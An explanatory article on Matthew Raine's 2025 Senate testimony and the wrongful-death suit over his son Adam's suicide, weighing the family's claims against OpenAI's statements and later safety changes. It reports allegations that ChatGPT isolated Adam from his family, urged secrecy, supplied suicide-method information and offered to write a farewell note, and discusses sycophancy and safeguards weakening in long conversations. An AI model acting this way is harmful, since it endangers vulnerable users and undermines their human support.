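# Matthew Raine's 2025 Senate testimony on ChatGPT and his son's suicide

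## Adam Raine's death and the lawsuit, April to August 2025

Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 16 September, Raine told a US Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had spent months coaching Adam towards suicide. The testimony drew attention partly because Raine and his wife Maria had just filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the first known wrongful death case against the company. Some 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

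The family's account of the chats is an allegation that no court has confirmed, and OpenAI disputes it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) covers the November 2025 filing in which the company denied that ChatGPT caused the death. In the United States, anyone who is thinking about suicide or worried about someone else can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

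### ChatGPT and GPT-4o

ChatGPT is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, software that OpenAI trains to predict one word after another. Adam's version used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released to free and paying users on 13 May 2024. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI's launch post, describes the model as a step towards "much more natural human-computer interaction". The model accepts text, images and sound, and it can answer speech in about a third of a second, roughly the pace of human conversation.

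GPT-4o's human-like manner matters to the case. The model writes in the first person and uses caring phrases such as "I'm here for you". Before Adam's death, OpenAI warned in a report that users might form social relationships with the model and need less human company, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). ChatGPT also stores details that a user mentions and draws on them in later conversations. According to the complaint, OpenAI switched this memory feature on by default, Adam left it on, and the stored details included his age.

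ChatGPT also tends to agree with the user, which AI researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training, in which OpenAI rates the model's answers and adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a model trained on their ratings can drift towards flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that went wrong in roughly this way, validating users' doubts and reinforcing their negative emotions.

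The Raines' lawyers quote OpenAI's admission in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the same update, that the model's responses were "overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI released that update on 24 and 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died, and withdrew it within days. A passage in the longer post is more relevant to the version he used. OpenAI wrote there that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that its pre-release checks included no specific test for it. The company had also seen memory make the problem worse in some cases.

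Software that users never see scores their messages and images for the probability that they contain self-harm, violence or sexual content. The effect of a score depends on what the company has built to act on it. Much of the Raines' case is that OpenAI had built nothing that would stop a conversation like Adam's.

### The chats, September 2024 to April 2025

Most of what the public knows about Adam's chats comes from excerpts his parents' lawyers chose for the complaint. OpenAI later objected that these "selective portions" needed context, Tuquero reports.

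Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish grammar. He also asked about universities and medical careers, and in October about California's driving rules. Oman Observer's *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, a syndicated New York Times article, reports that a long-standing bowel condition flared up that autumn and that he switched to an online programme to finish his school year at home. He stayed up late, but he still went to the gym with his brother almost every night, and his grades improved.

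In late autumn he started to write to ChatGPT about loneliness, anxiety, and a numbness after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. It answered with sympathy and open-ended questions. In December he disclosed suicidal thoughts. The lawyers argue that this message should have triggered every safeguard OpenAI had, but ChatGPT treated such thoughts as a common way of coping with anxiety. They allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods when he asked for it. By then he was paying for a monthly subscription.

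By March, according to the complaint, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and they eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The lawyers list four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, all of which Adam described to the chatbot. They emphasize replies that they say cut him off from his family. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see". After a difficult talk with his mother, it advised him against opening up to her for the time being. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it urged him to keep the matter inside the chat.

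The complaint says that ChatGPT gave Adam "perfunctory crisis resources", gently suggested that he reach out to someone, and advised him to get medical attention. According to the Oman Observer, his father later read the chats and found repeated helpline messages. The family objects that ChatGPT continued the conversation after each crisis referral, sometimes providing the information that the referral should have replaced. This charge is narrower than a claim that ChatGPT never told him to get help, and a count of referrals would do less to rebut it.

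In the last days of Adam's life, ChatGPT offered to help him write a letter to his parents. The lawyers date this exchange to five days before his death in their opening summary but to 10 April in their detailed account, a discrepancy that matters little to the claims. The final conversation was in the early hours of 11 April. His mother found him later that day.

Adam's parents had not known that he was suicidal. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) recalls that they got into Adam's phone about a week after his death, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media. They had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. Maria Raine, a social worker and therapist, concluded from the chats that ChatGPT had killed her son.

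### The flagged messages

According to the complaint, OpenAI's scoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, with 181 scoring above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers separately count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. Some press reports confused the two kinds of count. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), for example, says the monitoring system flagged "more than 200 mentions", but that figure is the lawyers' count of Adam's mentions.

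More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of 377, scored 50 percent or less, a figure that the lawyers leave out but that can be found by subtraction. A message therefore did not need a high probability score to be flagged, and the complaint gives no threshold.

The plaintiffs' lawyers tallied these figures themselves and do not explain how, though they present them as what "OpenAI's own systems recorded". They filed the tally at the start of the suit, before OpenAI had to hand over internal records. In December 2025 the Washington Post, in an article that Currier (2025) excerpts, described an analysis of Adam's account that the family's attorneys had shared with its reporters. The attorneys may have run his messages through OpenAI's scoring tool themselves, since the company offers it to outside developers. If so, the scores show what the tool could detect, which helps the argument that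 a safer design was feasible, but they do not show what anyone at OpenAI saw while Adam was alive.

The last image Adam uploaded scored 0 percent for self-harm risk, although the lawyers cite OpenAI documentation that puts the scoring tool's accuracy at up to 99.8 percent. Such a large error supports the claim that the safeguards were defective, but it gives less support to the claim that OpenAI's systems detected the danger that night and failed to act on it.

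### The suit of 26 August 2025

The Raines had set up a foundation in Adam's name, at first to help bereaved families with funeral costs. After they read the chats, a friend put them in touch with Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group that had already helped bring a similar case. In 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued the developer of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Its chatbots play characters, and people use them for friendship, romance or emotional support. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 at 14, after what The Public's Radio describes as an extended virtual relationship with one of the chatbots.

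In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and did not accept the company's argument that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output. The Raines' lawyers could therefore cite this ruling, but it did not bind a California state court. It also did not settle any facts, because refusing to dismiss a case only allows it to continue. Character.AI was also a different sort of product from ChatGPT, which Adam had first opened for homework.

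Jain's group and Edelson PC, a Chicago law firm, filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court and asked for a jury trial. The parents are suing for their own loss and as successors to the claims Adam could have brought. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the subsidiary that runs ChatGPT, the subsidiary that owns GPT-4o, chief executive Sam Altman personally, and up to ten employees and ten investors whom the plaintiffs could not yet name. The lawyers named Altman because they allege that he rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to release it a day before a Google launch.

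Most of the case rests on product liability, the law that holds sellers responsible for harm caused by a product's defective design or missing warnings. It applies only if ChatGPT is a product, which is not obvious for software whose output is words. The lawyers simply assert that it is. In a commentary on the case, the law firm Tyson & Mendes says it may be the first to test whether a chatbot is a consumer product that can cause an injury.

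The first claim is strict liability for defective design, which does not require the Raines to prove carelessness. According to the complaint, a design is defective under California law if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. The Raines must also show that the defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death. They point to features that encouraged dependence, OpenAI's conflicting written instructions for the model, and the lack of any mechanism to end conversations about self-harm.

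The Raines argue that a safer alternative existed because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. The comparison is a little weak, because the complaint's two examples of blocking, one involving a book and the other an image of a public figure, show ChatGPT declining a single request, not ending a conversation. In the second, it even invites the user to ask for something else. There is also a case for continuing the conversation. A member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that an earlier version gave a hotline and otherwise would not engage. Users found this jarring, and experts advised the company that continued dialogue might support people better. But that reasoning does not justify answering questions about suicide methods, which is the conduct at the centre of the Raines' allegations.

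The lawyers' best technical evidence probably comes from OpenAI. In August 2025 the company published test results for GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when given one harmful question at a time, but 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. The drop is relevant because Adam's conversations went on for months. The lawyers infer from the measured drop that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated questions before release.

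The second claim, strict liability for failure to warn, requires showing that OpenAI did not adequately warn of a danger it knew about, or could have known about given the science of the time. The lawyers cite psychological dependence, the limits of the safety features and the special risk to minors. They argue that with proper warnings, Adam's parents could have monitored or prevented his use of ChatGPT.

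Two negligence claims also concern design and warnings, but they depend on how OpenAI acted. The Raines must prove that OpenAI owed its users reasonable care, that it did less than a careful company would have done, and that this was a substantial factor in the death. A fifth claim, under California's law against unfair business practices, is against only the OpenAI companies. It is based partly on a state law that makes it a felony to deliberately encourage a suicide, and partly on the licensing rules for psychotherapists.

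The parents bring the wrongful death claim on their own behalf. They must show that the defendants' wrongful acts or neglect caused Adam's death, and they seek compensation for funeral costs and the loss of his companionship and future support. A second claim, the survival action, covers what Adam himself could have sued for, including his suffering before he died.

Causation is likely to be the hardest part of the case to prove. Jonathan Singer, a suicide prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told the New York Times that the reason people consider ending their lives is "rarely one thing." Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law at Santa Clara University, said in the same article that the law has no answer yet on when online services are liable for contributing to self-harm. The Raines have to persuade a jury that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, which can be one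 of several causes, and not just a place where he wrote about a crisis that other things had brought on.

The complaint puts no figure on the damages, which include punitive damages, a sum meant to punish and not to compensate. The Raines also want a court order to change the product. It would require OpenAI to:

- verify users' ages, and obtain parental consent and provide parental controls for minors
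- end conversations automatically when they turn to methods of self-harm or suicide, and build in refusals that users cannot get round
- tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts
- warn users about psychological dependence, and stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor

A more drastic demand appears in the body of the complaint but not in the formal list of requests at its end. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reported on the day of filing that the demand would require OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors if it had obtained those conversations without appropriate safeguards.

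## The testimony of 16 September 2025 and how far it can be checked

Three weeks after filing suit, Matthew Raine testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism on the afternoon of 16 September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing, and Richard Durbin of Illinois attended as the subcommittee's senior Democrat. Five more senators attended: the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Katie Britt, and the Democrats Amy Klobuchar, Richard Blumenthal and Peter Welch. Hawley swore in five witnesses and gave each five minutes. Raine also spoke on behalf of his wife, who did not testify.

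Hawley said he had invited the companies and had personally asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone, but nobody came. He did not say whether OpenAI was among those invited. Raine was under oath, which gives his account some weight, but nobody cross-examined him. The senators openly sided with the parents, and none challenged a witness on the facts. Many of the figures and quotations in Raine's testimony also appear in his lawyers' complaint, so neither document independently corroborates the other.

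Most of the other evidence concerned Character.AI and Meta. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said that her son began to harm himself after months on Character.AI, and that the company forced her claim into private arbitration, citing a contract that it said capped its liability at $100. Megan Garcia said the same company was withholding her son's last messages as trade secrets. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, said that in tests where his colleagues posed as teenagers, Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one conversation in five, even when they made obvious references to suicide. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association argued that chatbots built to agree with teenagers deprive them of practice in handling conflict, though he told Britt that the long-term effects need much more research.

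### Raine's statement

Raine told the senators that ChatGPT began as a homework helper, then became a confidant and finally a "suicide coach". He said it soon became Adam's closest companion, available at any hour and full of validation, and claimed to know him better than his brother did. Raine argued that this isolation "ultimately turned lethal". His main example was an exchange in which Adam wrote that he wanted his family to find out and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it inside the chat. Raine also said that when Adam worried his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT wrote that he was under no obligation to them and offered to write a farewell note.

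Raine said OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to beat its competitors. He also said that on the day Adam died, Sam Altman had talked publicly about learning from users "while the stakes are relatively low". "Low stakes for who?" Raine asked. He said the company's promises since the lawsuit, including a 120-day plan, were thin.

He ended by asking OpenAI and Altman to guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or, if they could not, to take GPT-4o off the market immediately. No company can honestly guarantee that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer, so in practice he was demanding that GPT-4o be withdrawn. This goes further than the lawsuit's formal requests, which would leave GPT-4o on sale with more safeguards.

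*Written Testimony* (2025), the longer statement Raine filed, includes two points he left out of his five-minute spoken testimony. The first concerns Altman's interview with Tucker Carlson the week before, in which, according to Raine, Altman "admitted for the first time" that 1,500 users a week could be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before they died by it. The second accuses OpenAI of knowing who such users are, because its systems flag their messages, and doing nothing when they "drop off the face of the earth". He wrote that the company does not call the authorities or the parents or report to regulators, and that "we only found out by chance".

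Altman had already conceded part of this. In the transcript by The Singju Post (2025), a site that publishes speeches and interviews, he tells Carlson that ChatGPT repeatedly shows such users a suicide hotline, "but we will not call the authorities for you". He thought it would be reasonable to start calling them for young people whose parents the company could not reach, but stressed that this was not yet OpenAI's position. The claim that OpenAI *knows who these people are* is harder to support. A program can score a message without any employee reading it, and Raine gave no evidence that anyone at the company had looked at Adam's account before Adam died.

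### His answers to the senators

Durbin asked the three parents what early signs they had noticed. The two mothers described sons who withdrew to their rooms. Raine said that Adam's death had been "a complete shock" and that he recognized a sign only in hindsight. He and Adam used to talk in the family's hot tub several nights a week, but in the last 30 to 45 days of Adam's life, Adam avoided him by going in before or after him. Raine thought his son was angry with him. The change fits Raine's account that ChatGPT was drawing Adam away from his family, but it would also fit depression with another cause.

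Britt asked what one thing companies or Congress should do. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said that ChatGPT had none when Adam used it. But he thought controls would not fix what he saw as a systemic fault, because he did not want ChatGPT to speak to a 20-year-old that way either. He wanted the product to have some morality built in, starting from the position that suicide is bad. He said OpenAI could do this because ChatGPT already shuts down conversations on some politically sensitive topics and users cannot work around it, and he invited listeners to try.

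Raine gave no example, and a refusal on politics shows only that OpenAI can make ChatGPT decline some subjects, not that it can reliably recognise a suicidal user over months of conversation. His lawyers have stronger evidence for the first point. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which reproduces OpenAI's guidelines, the company told ChatGPT from July 2022 to May 2024 to refuse requests for content promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm.

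Klobuchar pointed out that, by Raine's written account, ChatGPT had referred Adam to a hotline a number of times, and asked what more developers should do. Raine first questioned whether young people need AI companionship at all. He then said that, at a minimum, a chatbot should not discuss self-harm or suicide with a minor "whatsoever". Klobuchar also asked the panel whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Raine said no, because the technology was too dangerous and had moved too fast, and "we have to take this more serious, not less".

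Hawley returned to the exchange about wanting to be found, holding up a post on teen safety that Altman had published that morning. Raine told him that if ChatGPT had answered differently, "I believe Adam would be here today", though nobody can check whether that is true.

His description of the exchange can at least be checked against the complaint, and it is slightly off. Raine said that "a slightly earlier part of that discussion" had been about his wife failing to notice a sign of a previous attempt. Edelson PC dates that conversation to 24 March and the plea to be found to 27 March. Asked for ChatGPT's approximate words, Raine also recalled the reply "don't let them hurt you again", which is not among the lines the complaint quotes from that day. Neither he nor Hawley mentioned that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT offered to think through who "might be safest" to talk to in real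 life. ChatGPT also offered to "keep it just here, just us" as an alternative, so the fuller version still supports the charge of isolation, though it is a little less one-sided than the version the senators heard.

### The written answers of October 2025

After the hearing, two Democratic senators who had not attended sent witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record. In *Questions for the Record*, Cory Booker of New Jersey asked when a company should intervene in a conversation. Raine answered that conversations about self-harm should not take place between minors and ChatGPT, "period", because they come at the expense of people who could step in. Booker also asked about banning forced arbitration. Raine did not address a ban directly but wrote that no company should be able to use fine print to conceal evidence of harm to children.

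Raine told Booker that Congress should call Altman to testify about "what his company knew, when they knew it". He repeated this to Adam Schiff of California, adding that Altman should be asked whether he believes GPT-4o is safe and, if not, whether he will withdraw it at once. He also asked Congress to require safety testing and impose real penalties. When Schiff asked what parents should look out for, Raine objected to shifting the responsibility to them. He wrote that he and his wife would never have let their son Adam use ChatGPT if they had known it was designed to build emotional dependency.

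Some of Raine's claims changed between September and October. In October he was more careful about the flagged messages, writing "we *believe*" that OpenAI's systems were flagging Adam's chats. He had said in September that the company compressed its safety testing, but now he referred to "the safety testing OpenAI chose to skip". He also now stressed that ChatGPT often gave no crisis referral at all. OpenAI's account differs sharply on this point.

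### 1,275 mentions of suicide

Raine told the subcommittee that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, "six times more often than Adam did himself". The complaint on file that day, as Hendrix quotes it, gives the same figure and puts Adam's own mentions at 213. The ratio is 5.99, so Raine's "six times" is consistent with the complaint's figures.

In his answer to Schiff, Raine attributes the count of 1,275 mentions to "our analysis of the chats", which confirms that it comes from the family's side and not from OpenAI's records. The count may well be accurate, but it is unclear what counted as a mention. It could have been each use of the word, for example, or each message that contained it.

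A raw count also cannot separate a warning from encouragement. The word "suicide" appears in "Please call the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline" and would also appear in a reply that encouraged Adam. OpenAI said in its November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports a lower number, 74 warnings, from the Washington Post's article on Adam's account. If each referral used the word once, 100 referrals would make up about 8 percent of the 1,275 mentions, and 74 warnings about 6 percent. Even if the typical referral used it three times, most of the mentions would have come from other messages, so referrals probably do not explain the total. The remainder could include sympathy, definitions, questions about how Adam was feeling, and attempts to dissuade him, along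 with the replies at the centre of the lawsuit.

The ratio also doesn't account for how much each side wrote. In the exchanges that the complaint quotes, Adam typically writes a sentence or two and ChatGPT answers with a paragraph. If ChatGPT wrote six times as many words as he did, it could mention suicide six times as often without dwelling on the subject any more than he did. A fairer comparison would use mentions per thousand words on each side and count who raised the subject first in each conversation. Someone would also have to read and sort all 1,275 mentions. Until then, the figure supports the claim that ChatGPT discussed suicide with a 16-year-old at great length, which is serious in itself, but it does not show that ChatGPT was pushing him.

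### 1,500 users a week

Altman gave his number on 10 September, when Carlson pressed him to say what kept him awake. He said that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10 percent of the world talks to ChatGPT, which gives 1,500 people a week. He qualified the result with "assuming this is right" and continued: "They probably talked about it. We probably didn't save their lives."

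Both inputs are roughly correct. Fortune (2025) checked the first against the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 deaths a year, or about 13,850 a week. For the second, 700 million weekly users is 8.5 percent of a world population of about 8.2 billion. With those numbers, the answer falls to about 1,200 a week.

The weak part of the calculation is its assumption that people who die by suicide use ChatGPT at the same rate as everyone else, although both suicide and chatbot use vary a great deal by age and country. Even if that assumption holds, the calculation gives only the number of ChatGPT users who die by suicide in a week, for any reason and whether or not they ever discussed suicide with ChatGPT, so the claim that they "probably talked about it" was a further guess.

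Raine keeps some of this uncertainty in his written statement, where he says that 1,500 users "could be" talking explicitly about suicide. But he presents the number as an admission that Altman "knows exactly what the stakes are", then says that OpenAI knows who these people are. The estimate cannot support that, because Altman based it on world statistics, not OpenAI's own records. If anything, it suggests that he did not have a measured figure to hand. If so, OpenAI is arguably open to criticism, since its software scores messages for self-harm, but this is a different criticism from Raine's.

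### One week of safety testing

This claim comes from a Washington Post investigation from July 2024, which the Sun Journal republished in full. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party.

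An OpenAI representative from the team responsible confirmed that it had a single week for the tests. He said this was enough time to complete them but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and was "just not the best way to do it". He also said that the team had held dry runs beforehand and that company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the results were alarming. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the launch had been stressful but that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

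The week is therefore well established, and "chose to skip" is wrong. The Post's article does not include two other details in Raine's version, that OpenAI had planned *months* of testing and that it was racing Google. Both are in the complaint and may come from other coverage.

A bigger difficulty for Raine is that the tests belonged to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which deals with catastrophic risks. The company defined these as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Nothing in the Post's account suggests that another month of this testing would have examined how GPT-4o talks to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI did look at self-harm elsewhere. The *GPT-4o System Card*, its safety report on the model, lists disallowed content among the risks OpenAI evaluated. The company also recruited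 red teamers, who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, and their work covered self-harm.

That work evidently did not prevent the conversations in the complaint. But the one-week story is mainly evidence that the company's leaders let a launch date govern safety work. GPT-4o's poorer results in OpenAI's later tests of longer conversations are much more directly relevant to what happened to Adam. Raine did not mention those results at the hearing.

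### "While the stakes are relatively low"

Altman did say this on the date Raine gave. TED's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman talks ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence* (2025) gives the recording date as 11 April 2025. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, had asked why people were leaving OpenAI's safety team, and Altman pointed to the company's track record. Anderson replied that a track record was beside the point when the technology was growing exponentially more powerful and people feared that "we may wake up one day and the world is ending".

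In the transcript by The Singju Post (2025), Altman answered that a company has to care about safety "all along this exponential curve", and that "of course the stakes increase". He said the way to learn how to build safe systems is to release them to the world in steps and get feedback while the stakes are relatively low. He was comparing the models of 2025 with much more powerful future ones. He was not talking about teenagers or mental health, and he did not call the harm that ChatGPT might do to a single user unimportant.

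Raine's spoken version also joins two of Altman's phrases into one sentence and adds "we should" at the start. The written statement marks the joins with brackets and separate quotation marks, and the amended complaint quotes more of the passage, including the words about rising stakes. None of these versions misrepresents the policy, since Altman was defending the practice of releasing products and learning from what goes wrong.

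Raine's question, low stakes for whom, also still applies when Altman's remark is read in context. If a company finds faults by releasing a product, some of its users will encounter those faults first, and the stakes for them do not depend on how powerful later models become. Altman could reply that no laboratory test can reproduce what hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot, and that holding a model back until it is perfect would also delay any good it does. That argument supports releasing in steps, but it does not settle whether minors should have been among the first users, or whether anyone was watching for this kind of harm.

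Another part of the same conversation is more relevant to the family's case. Altman was promoting an upgrade to ChatGPT's memory, announced the day before, and said that the model would "get to know you over the course of your lifetime". He expected it to become an extension of the user and a "companion". The upgrade came too late to have shaped most of Adam's conversations, but Altman was presenting as an aim of the product the kind of long, personal relationship with ChatGPT that Raine complains his son had.

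## OpenAI's response in its product and in court, August 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025, before the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. On 26 August, the day of the lawsuit, it went further in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" but does not name Adam.

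### The admission about long conversations

OpenAI said it trains the model to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and refer users to crisis help. It said separate software blocks answers that break the rules, with stronger protections for minors. But the company wrote that these safeguards work best in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, the chatbot might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules.

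This is close to what the Raines allege, and it is probably OpenAI's most damaging concession. OpenAI gave little explanation for the failure. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one plausible explanation is that hundreds of earlier messages come to outweigh what the model learned from mostly short training examples. OpenAI said it had learned of the problem "over time" but gave no date. Edelson PC treats the post as proof that the company kept selling a product it knew was flawed, but that argument depends a good deal on when OpenAI learned of the problem.

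OpenAI also admitted that its blocking software sometimes let content through because it underestimated how severe the content was. That fits the complaint's allegation that Adam's last image scored zero for self-harm risk. The company said a small team reviewed flagged threats to other people and could alert the police, but that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

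### Teenagers and their parents

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, set out the 120-day plan that Raine called thin at the hearing. The plan ran to the end of the year. OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. These models work through a problem before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they had followed safety rules more consistently. OpenAI gave no dates for other items, such as easier access to emergency services.

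On the day of the hearing, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the three principles in the title conflict and that OpenAI would put safety first for users under 18. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with them in any setting. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Six days earlier, Altman had told Tucker Carlson that calling the authorities was not yet OpenAI's position.

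The new rules depend on knowing who is under 18. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, announced software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling it out in January 2026. According to Altman, the software treats users as minors when their age is in doubt, and OpenAI may ask for an identity document in some cases or countries. Age prediction would help with teenagers who hide their age, but it is less clear that this was the problem in Adam's case, because his parents' lawyers say ChatGPT already had his age stored in its memory.

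OpenAI announced parental controls on 29 September, according to *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Vaishnavi J, 2025). A parent sends an email invitation to link their account with their teenager's, and the teenager must be at least 13. Once the accounts are linked, stricter rules for the model's behaviour apply by default, and the parent can switch off features such as memory and chat history.

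When software flags a possible crisis in a child's chats, a small trained team reviews it before any alert goes to the parents. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification unless they have opted out, according to a company statement in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. Parents do not need to read their child's chats to receive an alert, but they must first link their account to the child's. Parents who think of ChatGPT as a study tool, as the Raines did, may see no reason to link accounts.

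*News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the case from the family's side, says the controls "were immediately proven ineffective" and links to a Washington Post article of 2 October, three days after the announcement. A journalist's test can show that a control fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary families. The summary also criticizes Altman for announcing on 14 October that OpenAI would relax restrictions and allow erotic conversations, which it says would deepen users' emotional bonds with the chatbot.

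### How many users, and how much better the answers got

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and some people may be in both groups.

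The 1.2 million figure counts users whose messages suggest that they are at risk, while Altman's 1,500 was a guess at how many users die by suicide, so the two are not comparable. The 1.2 million is based on ChatGPT conversations, but it is still rough. Because such conversations are rare, a detector sensitive enough to find most of them will also flag many harmless ones, and OpenAI warned that small changes in method could change its estimates a lot. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, since the same person may be counted in many weeks.

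OpenAI reported three main results for an updated GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August:

- In real conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rate of answers that fell short of its rules dropped by an estimated 65 percent.
- On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 91 percent of answers met the rules, up from 77 percent for the previous GPT-5.
- Clinicians who compared 630 answers found 52 percent fewer undesirable ones than from GPT-4o.

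These results agree, which is some evidence of a real improvement. On the difficult test, the failure rate fell from 23 to 9 percent, a drop of about 60 percent. But OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the conversations and published the scores. It also did not say what rate the 65 percent drop started from, so outsiders cannot work out how many bad answers remained. The 9 percent figure cannot be used to estimate this, because OpenAI picked those conversations for being likely to go wrong. The clinicians agreed with one another about which answers were acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

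In a separate test of long conversations, the one most relevant to Adam's case, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable. The test again used situations likely to cause failures. Its result can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 73.5 percent in the tests that the Raines' lawyers cite, because the conversations were different.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, five months after Raine demanded it. The company said it did so because only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. It did not present the withdrawal as a safety measure or as a response to the lawsuits.

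Two weeks later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October rate still held, about 1.35 million of them were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, who would get a notification when the user might need support. It had also begun testing its models on simulated long conversations about mental health.

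Later in 2026 OpenAI addressed a related weakness, that ChatGPT could overlook a warning sign from an earlier chat, by letting it use short safety summaries of past conversations. In its own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, OpenAI found that the summaries improved safe responses by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, also by OpenAI, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score deserves some attention because an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats a user in later conversations.

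### The amended complaint

On 22 October 2025, five days before OpenAI published its figures, the Raines amended their complaint. They kept the same seven claims, but *News Alert* describes a change of theory from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The change matters mainly for punitive damages, which in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud.

The new evidence comes from OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT, which since May 2024 have formed a document called the Model Spec. Edelson PC compares three versions:

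- **July 2022:** ChatGPT should refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm.
- **May 2024:** ChatGPT should let users with mental health problems feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources. It should not encourage or enable self-harm, but it should also not "change or quit the conversation".
- **February 2025:** Self-harm does not appear on the list of disallowed content. A section on risky situations tells ChatGPT to try to prevent imminent harm. The instruction never to quit the conversation remains, and so does the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm.

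The documents clearly support the family's claim that, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to stay in conversations of the kind Adam was having. The claim that the company twice removed its suicide safeguards is less certain.

The 2022 rule was narrower than the lawyers say when they claim it required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. It covered content that promotes self-harm, and a teenager who writes that he feels suicidal is not asking for that. OpenAI also said in its 26 August post that it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to such users with supportive language. If that is right, the move away from flat refusals began more than a year before GPT-4o.

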